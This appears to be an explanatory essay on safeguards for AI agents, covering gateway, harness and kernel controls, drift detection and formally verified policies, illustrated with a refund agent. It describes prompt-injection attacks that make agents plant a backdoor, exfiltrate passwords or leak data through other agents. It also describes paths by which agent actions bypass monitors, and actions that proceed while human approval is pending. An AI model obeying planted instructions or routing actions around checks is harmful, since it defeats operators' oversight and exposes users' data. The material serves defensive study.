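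An engineer can look for drift by rerunning Terraform's plan, since any unexpected change it lists means that the live system no longer matches the files. But the important changes are hard to find among the harmless ones, so Bhagvanthakur's tfdrift sorts changes by severity. Bhagvanthakur tested it on AWS by introducing 62 changes, of which eight affected security and 34 came from autoscaling. The ordinary plan reported all 62. Showing only the two highest severity levels cut this to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes. The paper gives the share as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%, and with so few cases the true rate could be much lower.

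By default, tfdrift gives tag changes its lowest severity rating. A team that read only the serious alerts would never learn that a server had lost its "Env" tag. The low rating may be reasonable if the tag is used only for accounting, but it would be a mistake if another rule used the tag to decide who could log in to the server.

Terraform's plan also ignores servers that Terraform didn't create. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) addresses this gap by testing ways to update the files to match the live system. It counts an update as correct only if it adds any resources that the files had left out. Such an update removes the drift, but it can also copy a fault from the live system into the files. If someone had deleted the tag by hand, a correct update would delete it from the file too, so the shop would need to run its rule again on the updated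 file.

Drift detection also relies on accurate readings of the live system. Abuzakuk and colleagues give the example of a tool that contacts a server's usual network address to test whether the server is reachable. If the network reassigns that address to another machine, the tool will contact the wrong machine and report that the server is healthy.

To study this problem, the team asked agents based on language models to diagnose faults in a test cloud while one monitoring tool silently returned nothing. Their system, RIVA, checks a setting with two different tools before drawing a conclusion about it. It succeeded in 46.7% of tasks when the log tool was broken and 53.3% when the metrics tool was, compared with 25.9% and 28.6% for an ordinary agent. With only one check, RIVA did no better than the ordinary agent, which suggests that the second check made the difference. But RIVA succeeded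 in only 43.8% of tasks when all the tools worked, so chance probably had a large effect on the figures. When the team required three checks, RIVA completed no tasks, because the test environment didn't offer three independent ways to check the same thing.

Neither project measured how often real systems drift, because both teams introduced the faults themselves. Bhagvanthakur cites a report in which two thirds of organizations experience measurable drift every week. The report comes from Firefly, which sells tools for managing infrastructure as code, and independent figures are hard to find. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show what share of written safeguards has stopped working, because one altered tag among thousands of servers could put an organization in the affected group.

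### The value of early scans

Early scans are still useful. More than half of the faults in *Inside Job* were visible in the files, and a scan can find a missing network policy there without anyone installing the 287 applications. Most of the repairs that Bufalino and colleagues recommend are also edits to the files. Once a team knows about a type of fault, a scan can often keep it from reaching customers again.

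Early repairs should also be much cheaper. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) cites an estimate that fixing a misconfiguration costs $25 during development and up to $15,900 in production. The paper attributes the estimate to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body, but does not explain how the figures were calculated. It is plausible that early fixes cost less, since a developer can correct a missing tag in a minute, but the difference may not be this large for an ordinary fault.

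A scan prevents a fault only if someone acts on the result. Ghorab and colleagues ran three scanners on the early and stable versions of 73 Helm projects. They found 336 misconfigurations in the early versions, and developers had corrected only 72 of them by the stable release. The stable versions also contained 21 new ones. Developers fixed 55% of the problems with resource limits and health checks but only 16% of those with access and privileges. These results show that faults a scanner could have reported before release often remain in the released version, which is a reason to let a failed scan block the release. They don't show that scanning fails, because the original developers may never have seen the warnings.

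KubeFence uses early analysis to build a runtime check. Kubernetes' standard access controls decide who may create an application but not which settings the application may have. An intruder with a stolen password could therefore submit an application that takes control of its host machine. To prevent this, KubeFence works out from a Helm chart which settings a legitimate installation could use:

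1. It replaces ordinary default values with their types, such as "any whole number", and fixes security settings at safe values.
2. It generates enough versions of the chart to include every listed option at least once.
3. It merges these versions into one list of permitted fields and values.
4. A proxy in front of the API server compares each incoming request with the list and rejects anything else.

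Cesarano and Natella configured the API server to accept outside connections only from the proxy, to achieve complete mediation. They tested five applications, which needed 56 to 174 of the 4,882 fields that Kubernetes offers, and submitted 15 malicious requests for each. KubeFence blocked all of them, while the standard access controls, which don't examine individual fields, blocked none. KubeFence added 27 to 85 milliseconds to each deployment and did not interfere with legitimate deployments.

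KubeFence will permit a dangerous setting if the chart uses it, and it will block a setting that the chart omits even if an engineer has a good reason to use it. Requests from Kubernetes' internal components don't go through the proxy.

### From servers to agents

The lessons about settings should apply to agents with almost no change. The AWS gateway for agents has a LOG_ONLY mode that resembles Gatekeeper's dryrun, and any policy service can become unreachable or contain a forgotten exemption. The warning about monitors that only read configuration also applies, because a dashboard could show the refund policy as active while the agent pays customers by another route.

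Other findings depend on configurations that are declared in advance and change slowly. A tool needs a description of the correct state to detect drift. The shop can write that description for its agent's harness, including the tool list, permissions and gateway mode, and check those for drift like any other settings. But it can't specify the agent's correct actions in advance, because the right refund depends on what each customer says.

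KubeFence's approach has the same limit. A shop could derive from its tool definitions that a refund request contains an order number and an amount, and block any request with extra fields. But the check would not establish whether this customer should get $90. Bufalino and colleagues could also learn a lot by starting each application twice, because a program tends to open much the same ports every time, but two conversations with an agent are much weaker evidence of how it will behave in a third.

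Later audits are also less useful for correcting agents' mistakes. Failing open is acceptable for Gatekeeper partly because an engineer who finds an unlabeled application the next morning can usually add the label. If the refund gateway failed open during an outage, the shop might never recover the payments that the audit found. For actions like these, the shop should set the gateway to fail closed and have employees handle refunds until it works again.

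## Which of an agent's actions do runtime checks see?

A refund gateway checks only the requests that reach it, even if it fails closed. Without complete mediation, its log is evidence only about the actions it checks, though people who favor monitoring regard the log as direct evidence of what the agent did. The shop therefore needs to know which actions the gateway checks.

### What each position can read

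A gateway sits between the harness and the tool servers, which are separate programs that provide tools to the agent. The gateway receives complete requests, so it can detect that the agent is trying to refund $150 on a particular order. It receives nothing when the harness runs a tool itself.

A check inside the harness runs just before the harness carries out a tool call. It can read the tool's name, the arguments and the state of the conversation, and it works for both local and remote tools. It doesn't cover operations that skip that step.

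A check in the operating-system kernel applies to the agent's processes and to any programs they start. Nearly everything an agent does outside its own memory involves the kernel, so a check there can cover the widest range of actions. However, the kernel works with file paths and network addresses, so the check could detect that the agent had connected to the payment provider, but usually not whether it was refunding $9 or $900. It also detects activity from unrelated programs on the same machine.

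*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that sets out to tidy up some code, reads a malicious web page, and inserts a backdoor instead. A monitor in the harness would record a successful request to run a script, and one in the kernel would record a shell process writing to a file, but neither record would show that anything went wrong.

AgentSight tries to close this gap by joining the two records. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, restricted programs inside the kernel, to capture the agent's system activity and its decrypted traffic with the model. It links the two by process ancestry, timing and shared text such as file names. In one test, a planted instruction made an agent send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model correctly identified an attack. But AgentSight only observes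 actions and does not block them, and its final judgment comes from a model.

### Fifteen paths and eight designs

Measuring how much a control covers requires a list of the ways an agent can act. Toyoda, Leung and U's *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect, grouped into nine families, and compares them with eight designs: no control, three versions of a gateway, the harness's own permission checks, those checks plus a gateway, a policy engine inside the harness, and a kernel control.

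Each path has one of three results under a given design. The design checks the action if it crosses an enforcement point, and the action bypasses the design if it crosses none. The action counts as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a general block on network connections, stops it.

| Family of paths | Number of paths | Basic gateway checks | Harness checks | Kernel position checks |
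|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and operations inside the harness process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Processes that the harness starts | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Network connections other than tool calls | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tool-server calls over HTTP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool-server calls on the same machine | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tool-server calls made from within another tool | 1 | 0–1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delegation to another agent | 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1 |
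| Tasks handed to a scheduler or similar service | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Channels other than tool calls | 3 | 0–1 | 0 | 3 |
| **All paths** | **15** | **1–4** | **5–6** | **13–14** |

The counts are ranges because coverage of some paths depends on how a team sets up the system. For example, a harness check covers a second agent only if that agent shares the same check or inherits its settings. Regardless of setup, a basic gateway covers at least one path, harness checks cover at least five, and the kernel position covers at least 13.

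Harness checks are certain to cover five of the 15 paths. Adding a gateway doesn't raise that number, because the harness already checks the HTTP calls that the gateway receives, though the gateway can inspect details of those calls that the harness can't. Five other paths cross no enforcement point in any design without kernel checks, so combining gateways with harness checks wouldn't cover them. Kernel checks miss tools whose effects stay in the harness's own memory, but harness checks cover those tools.

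Toyoda and colleagues also wrote a procedure for analyzing a product's source code. For each path, the analyst identifies what the product would have to intercept, looks for code that intercepts it, and records the relevant file. The verdict is "checkable", "not checkable", "conditional" or "uncertain". When the researchers sorted existing products into the eight designs, gateways were the largest group, and almost no products used the kernel position.

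### Fifteen actions on a real system

The second half of the study tests these predictions by running the controls. The test has four steps:

1. The test program starts the harness, the control and a kernel sensor, and then requests an action that the policy forbids. It continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal.
2. It replays 15 fixed actions through the harness. No model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
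3. The sensor, an eBPF tool called Tracee, records what happened in the kernel.
4. The test program compares the control's log with the sensor's record and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented.

The first step includes a forbidden request because a control can be running before it starts enforcing anything, which would make every action look like a bypass. Shops have a similar reason to run this test. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of controls for agents, allows every action if a developer forgets to load any policies, even though the dashboard may show the agent as "governed".

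The study also checks the control's log against the kernel record. If the log shows that the control refused an action, the test program searches the kernel record for signs of that action and accepts the refusal only if it finds none.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight were direct actions: writing files, launching processes, connecting to the network and accessing credentials.

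Microsoft's toolkit served as the gateway. In the basic gateway design, it made decisions only about tool calls sent over HTTP, although Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) says that the toolkit's policy engine "intercepts every agent's action before execution" and compares the engine to a kernel. The package in the test is named "agent-os-kernel", but it doesn't run in the operating-system kernel. In its list of limitations, Microsoft describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware and recommends isolating the agent with operating-system and network controls as well.

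The test was fair for the gateway position, since a Microsoft post for developers also places the toolkit between the agent and its tool servers. But the toolkit can also attach to several agent frameworks from the inside. The study didn't test those integrations, which might cover more of the agent's actions.

Other gateway setups controlled more actions. Adding a block on direct network access stopped both direct network actions. Routing the local tool servers through the gateway as well let it check both types of tool call. Together, these measures should leave six actions uncontrolled: the file writes, process launches and credential accesses.

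Harness checks with a gateway in front, but without the network block, checked all seven tool calls but none of the eight direct actions, which all took effect without any policy decision. ActPlane, the kernel control in the study, had almost the opposite coverage.

| Actions | Harness checks plus gateway | ActPlane in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tool calls | 7 checked | 0 checked |
| 8 direct actions | 0 checked | 7 checked |
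| All 15 | 7 checked, 8 unchecked | 7 checked, 8 unchecked |

If the two sets of controls didn't interfere with each other, together they would check 14 of the 15 actions. The researchers didn't test this combination, but they recommend pairing harness checks with kernel monitoring.

### Why process launches went unchecked

According to the predictions, harness checks cover subprocess execution, but the process launches in the experiment bypassed those checks, apparently because the predictions and the experiment involved different paths. When a model requests a shell command through a tool call, the harness checks the call, and the prediction counts the command as part of that call. The experiment did not include this path.

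It included only four kinds of action: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls to a local server, direct network connections, and operations that code in the harness process performs directly. The process launches presumably belong to the last group, where there is no separate tool call for the harness to check. The result therefore doesn't show that harness checks miss ordinary shell commands.

The boundary of that last group is also debatable. The *guardscope* paper uses Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as its example of the group, and predicts that every harness check will miss such operations. But Anthropic says in its documentation that these tools follow permission rules, and according to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code applies the rules before the tool runs. A harness that checks each file request this way would do better than the paper predicts.

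Claude Code's checks also differ in which actions they cover. Its optional sandbox has the operating system restrict shell commands and any processes they start. According to Anthropic, the sandbox doesn't cover the file tools or local tool servers. A user who blocks a folder only in the sandbox's settings would still need a permission rule to keep the file-reading tool out of it.

### The kernel control

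ActPlane lets an agent or its operator write rules about system activity and enforces them with eBPF. One sample rule stops a coding agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since it last edited a source file. To enforce rules about data flow, ActPlane attaches labels to files and processes, which provide some of the context that a single system call lacks. For example, a process that reads a password file acquires the file's label, and a rule can then block any process with that label from connecting to an outside server.

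*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the system of the same name on 38 rules from real software projects, using 190 recorded sessions of coding work. The system produced the right outcome in 75.8% of the sessions, while three controls that examine tool calls did so in 45% to 49%. Most of the difference came from sessions in which a tool call started a program that then took the forbidden action. ActPlane increased running times by 1.9% to 8.4%.

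A right outcome required ActPlane to detect the violation and the agent to comply after a warning. Without explanations, ActPlane detected 75.4% of the violations, close to the full version's 77.2%, but only 53.7% of its outcomes were right. Much of ActPlane's advantage over the tool-call controls therefore depended on the explanations it gave the agent.

These results are consistent with ActPlane missing all seven tool calls in the later study, because the rules in ActPlane's own test concerned system activity, such as running a program or deleting a file, while the seven calls were requests to tool servers. Like the Linux permission checks, ActPlane acts only at its hooks in the kernel, and none of them covered the channels those requests used. ActPlane's written promise is accurate on this point because it covers only events that reach a hook: "every event delivered to a configured hook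 is checked."

ActPlane also missed one direct action, a network send, because of a documented gap in its hooks. It allowed six of the seven actions it checked and denied the other, a process launch, by killing the process at launch.

### What a design can predict

On the paths they tested, Toyoda and colleagues' runs confirmed the predictions for the gateways and harness checks. They report that the runs also confirmed the predictions for the kernel design, but that overstates the result. In the table, the kernel position covers both types of tool call, while ActPlane covered neither. They explain the mismatch by treating the kernel prediction as an upper limit on what any product in that position could check.

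If an action crosses no enforcement point, no run can produce a decision about it, and the tests confirmed this for every gateway and harness design. An engineer can therefore tell from the design alone that the refund gateway will miss a payment made by another route. But a control's position doesn't show that it checks everything it could.

Reading the product's code and documentation gives a better estimate. An engineer who read ActPlane's list of hooks could have predicted the missed network send, and might have predicted the missed tool calls. But the code's effect also depends on the machine. ActPlane's programs failed to load on two versions of the Linux kernel that the researchers tried, so they ran it on a third. On either of those two versions, the control would have checked nothing, even if a reviewer had found all the right hooks in the source.

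This partly supports the case for monitoring, because finding out what ActPlane covered on that machine required a run. But ActPlane's own log was not enough, because the seven tool calls left no entry in it. The researchers knew about the calls because they had chosen the actions themselves and had a second record to compare with the log.

### From replayed actions to a live agent

The figure of eight unchecked actions in 15 depends on which actions the researchers put in the test, so it isn't an estimate of how often real agents escape their controls. An agent that only looks up orders and issues refunds through one gateway might have nearly all its actions checked, while a coding agent that constantly edits files might have a much smaller share checked. The study also can't show which paths a model would choose, because no model took part.

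The predictions for the other 11 paths, including all those whose coverage depends on the setup, rest on analysis alone. The researchers compiled the list of paths in discussions with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. They classified most of the existing products from documentation rather than by running them, and ActPlane was the only kernel control they tested.

Some results seem robust. The basic gateway design gave the same counts with two independently written harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw. The gateway designs, with and without harness checks, also gave the same counts on two types of processor.

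Repeating the measurement on a live agent would be harder because the kernel sensor doesn't record which tool call caused an event or what data the event carried. In the experiment, the researchers could match events to actions because they had fixed each action's target in advance. The shop can't fix targets for a model that chooses its own actions. After each update, though, the shop could replay a fixed set of refunds, file operations and network connections, which would at least show whether a category had lost its check.

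An action also counts as checked even if the policy permits everything, so a checked action wasn't necessarily decided correctly. The study didn't measure how well any control resists an attacker.

Checking one action also does not hold back the others. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks, five of which can pause for human approval before an action. In all five, the pause held the action that needed approval but let another action go ahead in parallel. A refund agent might therefore tell a customer that the money is on its way while an employee is still deciding whether to approve the refund. These tests used small programs that contained no model. In ordinary customer-service tasks from τ-bench, models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear.

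### One policy at several positions

A team that combines several controls usually wants them to apply the same policy. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, used a system called Oathpost to examine whether they do. Oathpost can check an action inside the agent's program, at a gateway, at a network proxy, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. All four checks query the same decision service.

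Shaw sent the same test cases through all four positions and compared the results from the other three with those from the check inside the program. The decision, the reasons and the audit record matched in all 1,865 comparisons. In five further cases, a defect stopped the hook from querying the decision service.

But many cases could not be compared, because a position had no way to pass on the information that a rule needed. Of 1,540 cases, this affected 1,195 at the gateway, 1,188 at the hook and 367 at the proxy. Most of the gaps at the gateway and the hook came from how Shaw configured the tests, and a different setup could close them. The other 317 at the gateway and 331 at the hook came from limits of Oathpost itself. Shaw built both Oathpost and its tests, so other systems may behave differently.

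These gaps matter because a missing detail can keep a rule from being applied. Suppose the shop's policy lets the agent connect only to the payment provider's address. If the gateway doesn't pass on a call's destination, Oathpost marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the call. The gateway has checked the call and the log contains a decision, but the destination was never compared with the permitted address. A reviewer would find this by reading the result for each rule, but not by counting logged decisions.

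Two recent designs for agent controls suggest how suppliers should describe what their controls cover. *Metis* (2026) holds that a control must report which paths to an effect it covers, because an agent can often produce the same effect through different tools. *ZeroGate* (2026) adds that a supplier should leave uncovered paths out of any claim about enforcement and clearly label parts that only observe. For the refund agent, an honest claim might be that the gateway blocks unapproved refunds above $100 made through the refund tool. The shop would then know it still had to check store credit and direct connections to the payment provider.

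## What can code inspection settle when a model chooses the action?

The claim that a gateway blocks every unapproved refund above $100 covers refunds that nobody has requested yet. A model will choose those requests, and its choices aren't in any file that a reviewer can read. This suggests an argument against relying on code inspection for agents at all:

1. What an agent does depends on its model's outputs.
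2. The model's outputs are not in the code.
3. Therefore, reading the code cannot show what the agent will do.
4. Whether a safeguard works depends on what the agent will do.
5. Therefore, reading the code cannot show whether a safeguard works.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may decide differently when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning, and that text planted in a tool's result can redirect it. A copy of the model wouldn't help a reviewer much, because its output also depends on a customer message that nobody has written yet.

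The argument goes wrong at step 4, which is true of a safeguard that works by influencing the model, such as an instruction in its prompt, but not of a check inside the refund tool. That check runs after the model has chosen, so to verify it, a reviewer has to know what the harness does with any refund request, but not which requests will arrive. A reviewer can therefore establish limits on what the agent is able to do by reading the code, even though this won't predict what the agent will do.

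### Model output as input

Ordinary software raises the same problem. A bank's programmers can't predict what customers will type into a transfer form, but they can make sure that the form rejects negative amounts. The model of computation that Hamlen and colleagues use, which separates a program's text from an input tape of things unknown in advance, makes the point exact. For rules about single runs, such as the refund limit, it defines compliance as follows:

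M obeys the policy if and only if, for every input σ, the run of M on σ obeys the rule.

For the refund agent, M is the harness, and the input σ contains the customers' messages, the tools' results, the employees' answers and everything the model outputs. A reviewer has M but not σ, which can be enough to settle a claim about every σ. The model's randomness is no special obstacle, because σ also includes the results of random choices.

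Under this definition, a proof about every possible output still holds when the shop replaces its model and leaves the code alone, because the new model changes only how likely each output is. A measurement of how often the old model misbehaved may not hold for the new one.

Testing every possible run of an agent one by one is impractical because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that can call any of 10 tools at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible sequences of calls, before counting the different arguments for each call. A computer that tested a billion sequences a second would need more than 3,000 years.

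A proof can avoid checking 10^20 cases by examining one step at a time. Suppose the reviewer wants to show that no refund above $100 ever goes out without approval. This is true at the start of a run, when the agent has paid nothing. The reviewer then shows that if it is true before a step, it is still true afterward, whichever tool the model calls. Nine of the ten tools cannot move money, and the refund tool pays more than $100 only after an approval. The reviewer has examined only 10 cases, and the result holds for runs of any length.

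The proof fails if one of the other nine tools can run arbitrary commands and the agent's process has access to the payment provider's password. The model could then output a short program that pays a customer directly, so in effect it can write part of M. Agent Audit, a scanner by Zhang and colleagues, uses taint analysis to look for similar routes from model output to dangerous operations, but it doesn't test whether a malicious message would make the model take one. Zhang and colleagues argue that many security failures in agents come from the surrounding software rather than from the model. Where that is true, the cause is in text that a reviewer can read.

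### Three ways to write the refund rule

How much code inspection can settle depends on how the shop implements its rule. It could put a fixed check in the refund tool, have a second model judge each refund (a model-based guardrail), or tell the agent in its prompt to ask before refunding more than $100.

| Safeguard | What the code establishes | What only runs can show | What a new model changes |
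|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check | Any refund above $100 through this tool waits for approval | Whether the live system includes the check, and how carefully employees decide | Which refunds the agent requests, but not how the check treats them |
| Model-based guardrail | The harness consults the second model before paying, and a "deny" stops the payment | How often the second model decides correctly | The error rate, whether the shop replaces the agent's model or the guardrail's |
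| Prompt instruction | The harness sends the instruction to the model | How often the agent follows it | Possibly everything about how well it works |

A change of model can make even the fixed check less effective. If the conversation shows that large refunds cause delays, a new model might offer two payments of $75 instead of one of $150. The check would still work as written, but the shop would need a limit on the total refunded across several calls to achieve the check's purpose.

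Inspecting the code can settle some important questions about the guardrail, such as whether a refund goes through when the second model times out or returns output that the harness can't interpret. But replacing only the agent's model can change the guardrail's error rate, because the guardrail then receives different requests, perhaps with more persuasive explanations attached.

Published results for such guardrails vary widely. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, Shi and colleagues found that three models trained to detect malicious instructions had high rates of both false alarms and missed attacks. In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) gave a general-purpose model the security policy and asked it to judge compliance. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, no attack succeeded with any of the four models they tried. A reviewer would find similar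 code in both cases, with a call to a model followed by a branch that depends on its answer.

A prompt-level safeguard can be present in the code and still fail almost completely. One common technique puts markers around the user's request and tells the model to follow only the text between them. Reading the code would confirm that the markers are there. But in tests by Miculicich and colleagues, attacks planted in tool results succeeded 60.0% of the time against GPT-4.1 with no safeguard and 64.3% with the markers. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 63.8% with no safeguard and 60.8% with the markers.

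Code inspection can verify a fixed check, and it can show whether the harness calls the guardrail and acts on the result. It can't establish whether the model will follow prompt instructions or how good the guardrail's decisions will be, because those depend on model outputs.

### Letting the model decide less

Developers can make inspection more useful by moving decisions from the model into code. The simplest way is a fixed workflow. The shop's program could always look up the order, calculate the refund from the price, request approval if the amount is above $100, and then pay. The model would only sort messages into types and write the replies. With three message types, each leading to one fixed series of steps, a reviewer would have three paths to examine.

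An agent that follows a fixed workflow can't handle a request its developer didn't anticipate, such as a customer who wants to combine two returns and change an address. Many pre-deployment methods nevertheless depend on such a workflow. Of the 38 studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, 15 describe methods that check plans before execution, and most of those methods require a finite workflow specified in advance.

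Permission rules let the model choose the order of its actions but limit which ones can take effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The shop could replace the condition with "the amount is above $100".

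AgentSpec tests its rules on an agent that controls a robot, using hazardous instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop. The agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category without the rules, and none in any of the ten categories with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average.

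A reviewer still has to read each rule closely, because two AgentSpec rules can be identical except for the line that sets the response. If the response is "stop", the code determines what happens. If the response prompts the language model to reconsider its own action, a model again makes the decision.

### Rules that a model writes

Fixed rules can't easily adapt to each task. An assistant may need to send email for one request but not for the next. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each task, listing the permitted tools and arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call against the policy and blocks any that no rule allows.

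The policy may have to change as the agent learns more, and a malicious document could trick the model into writing a looser one. To prevent this, Progent compares the sets of calls that the two policies allow. If A(P) is the set allowed by the current policy and A(P′) the set allowed by the proposed one, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An SMT solver makes this comparison, as it does for Cedar policies. If it finds a call that only the new policy allows, the change needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore never grow without approval, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the policies. A reviewer can verify this from Progent's code without seeing any of the policies the model will write.

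In tests with GPT-4o, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. Progent had little effect on ordinary tasks. But these tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so they did not measure the effect of the guarantee about growing permissions. They mainly measured how well GPT-4o writes narrow policies. When Shi and colleagues had other models write the policies, attack success on AgentDojo varied but stayed below 5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review would not always be a heavy burden.

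*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. The solver can prove that one policy is narrower than another, but not that either fits the task.

Another problem for the shop is that Progent assumes the user is honest and attacks come from outside material, such as emails. The refund agent's user is the customer, who may be the attacker. A model that wrote a new policy from each customer's message could grant whatever the customer asked for. The shop could prevent this with what Progent calls a generic policy, a fixed set of rules that takes priority over the ones written for each task. The $100 limit would belong in that policy, where an engineer could inspect it in advance.

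### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design for resisting planted instructions, commits the agent to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a short Python program that calls the tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and answers questions about it, but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check each tool call against a security policy.

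For the refund agent, the trusted request would have to come from the shop rather than the customer. It might be "read this message, find the order, and refund the price if the goods arrived damaged". The privileged model would turn that into a program with one lookup, one question about damage and one possible refund. If the customer's message also included a demand for a list of other customers, it couldn't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the message.

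The plan is still a model's output, so it isn't in the repository. But it exists as a complete program before the agent reads the message, and the shop could in principle run static analysis on it then. A reviewer can verify the interpreter in advance, since it has to keep untrusted text away from the privileged model whatever plan that model writes.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on teams of agents in which one agent passes tasks to others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, so their results also show the effect of changing the model while keeping the surrounding code the same.

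| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the model without CaMeL, and hardly at all with it. A low figure in the middle column can reflect a weak model rather than a resistant one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have failed at the attacker's task too. GPT-5.5's perfect score applies only to the attacks in this benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which some attacks succeeded against every leading model.

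The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the connection between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent treated the database's contents as untrusted, but it pasted the summary into its message to a second agent. The second agent treated that whole message as a trusted request, so its plan included emailing the data to the outside address.

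The researchers also proved that this weakness follows from the design. If agents can pass tool results to each other as instructions, and any tool can return untrusted text, then some request will let that text influence another agent's plan. They could prove this without running the system, but they had to run it to find that the benchmark's attacks exploited the weakness less than 1% of the time. All the attacks failed when the agents sent data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model couldn't read.

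A proof about a design may not hold for the program that implements it. When untrusted data affects a value by determining which branch of the program runs, CaMeL's interpreter can miss the influence and may leave the value labeled "trusted". Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version inherits this fault.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before reading the data. For example, if an order number is wrong, an ordinary refund agent can search by email address instead, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already included that possibility.

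A fixed plan also doesn't guarantee a correct refund, so the shop would still need its $100 check. A customer can still lie about the damage, which would determine which branch of the plan runs. The experiments used no security policies at the tool calls, so they tested whether attackers could add actions but not whether they could influence the details of permitted ones.

### Verifying the check before using it

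VeriGuard applies formal proof to the check itself. A language model turns a written security request into a Python function that decides whether an action may go ahead. It also writes conditions that the function must satisfy. After some automated tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

{C_pre} p {C_post}.

This means that if the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, the conditions C_post will hold when it finishes. For the shop, C_pre might be that the amount is a positive number, and C_post might be that the function returns "allow" only if the amount is at most $100 or an employee has approved it. If the proof fails, the model receives the verifier's error report and revises the code.

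The proof covers every amount, but it only helps if the function receives the right one. In Miculicich and colleagues' experiments, a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text at runtime. If the agent proposes a refund of $900 and the extracting model reads $90, the verified function will correctly allow a $90 refund and the shop will pay $900. The shop can avoid this error by taking the amount directly from the structured tool call, but it can't do this for arguments that exist only in prose, such as the reason for a return.

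VeriGuard and the model-based guardrail both stopped all the attacks in Agent Security Bench, but VeriGuard interfered less with the agents' work. Under attack, agents completed between 57% and 85% of their tasks with VeriGuard, depending on the model, and between 40% and 68% with the guardrail. With no attack and no safeguard, agents completed between 62% and nearly 100%.

Formal proof may not explain this result. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. Task completion depended on how the system responded to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 38% of their tasks when the system blocked the forbidden action, and 63% under the same policy when it halted only the suspicious tool call and asked the agent for a new plan. Proof is still valuable against attacks that the benchmark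 doesn't include, but these results can't measure that benefit.

### Rules about meaning and intent

Supporters of runtime monitoring might argue that these designs work only for simple rules, such as a limit on an amount. Many of the rules a shop cares about depend on meaning, such as refunding only customers whose goods really arrived damaged, or never misleading anyone about their rights. Code inspection can't establish that every reply will be honest.

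But monitors have much the same difficulty. A monitor can record that the agent paid $90 after a customer reported a broken vase, but no formula over tool names and amounts can determine whether the vase was broken. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish enforcement mechanisms that fail because they lack the computing power to reach a decision from those that fail because they can't observe the events the policy depends on. In the second case, no other mechanism with the same observations would do better, so replacing the static analysis with a monitor won't help if nothing in the shop's records indicates whether the vase was broken.

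The Progent paper excludes a similar problem from its claims. An attacker might persuade a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product over equally valid alternatives, and the agent would then make only calls that the task permits. On Agent Security Bench, most of the attacks that got past Progent used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

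A monitor has an advantage with such rules because it can use the customer's actual message and photographs and can refer doubtful cases to an employee. But if the monitor uses a language model to interpret the message, it becomes a model-based guardrail, and the shop has to measure its error rate.

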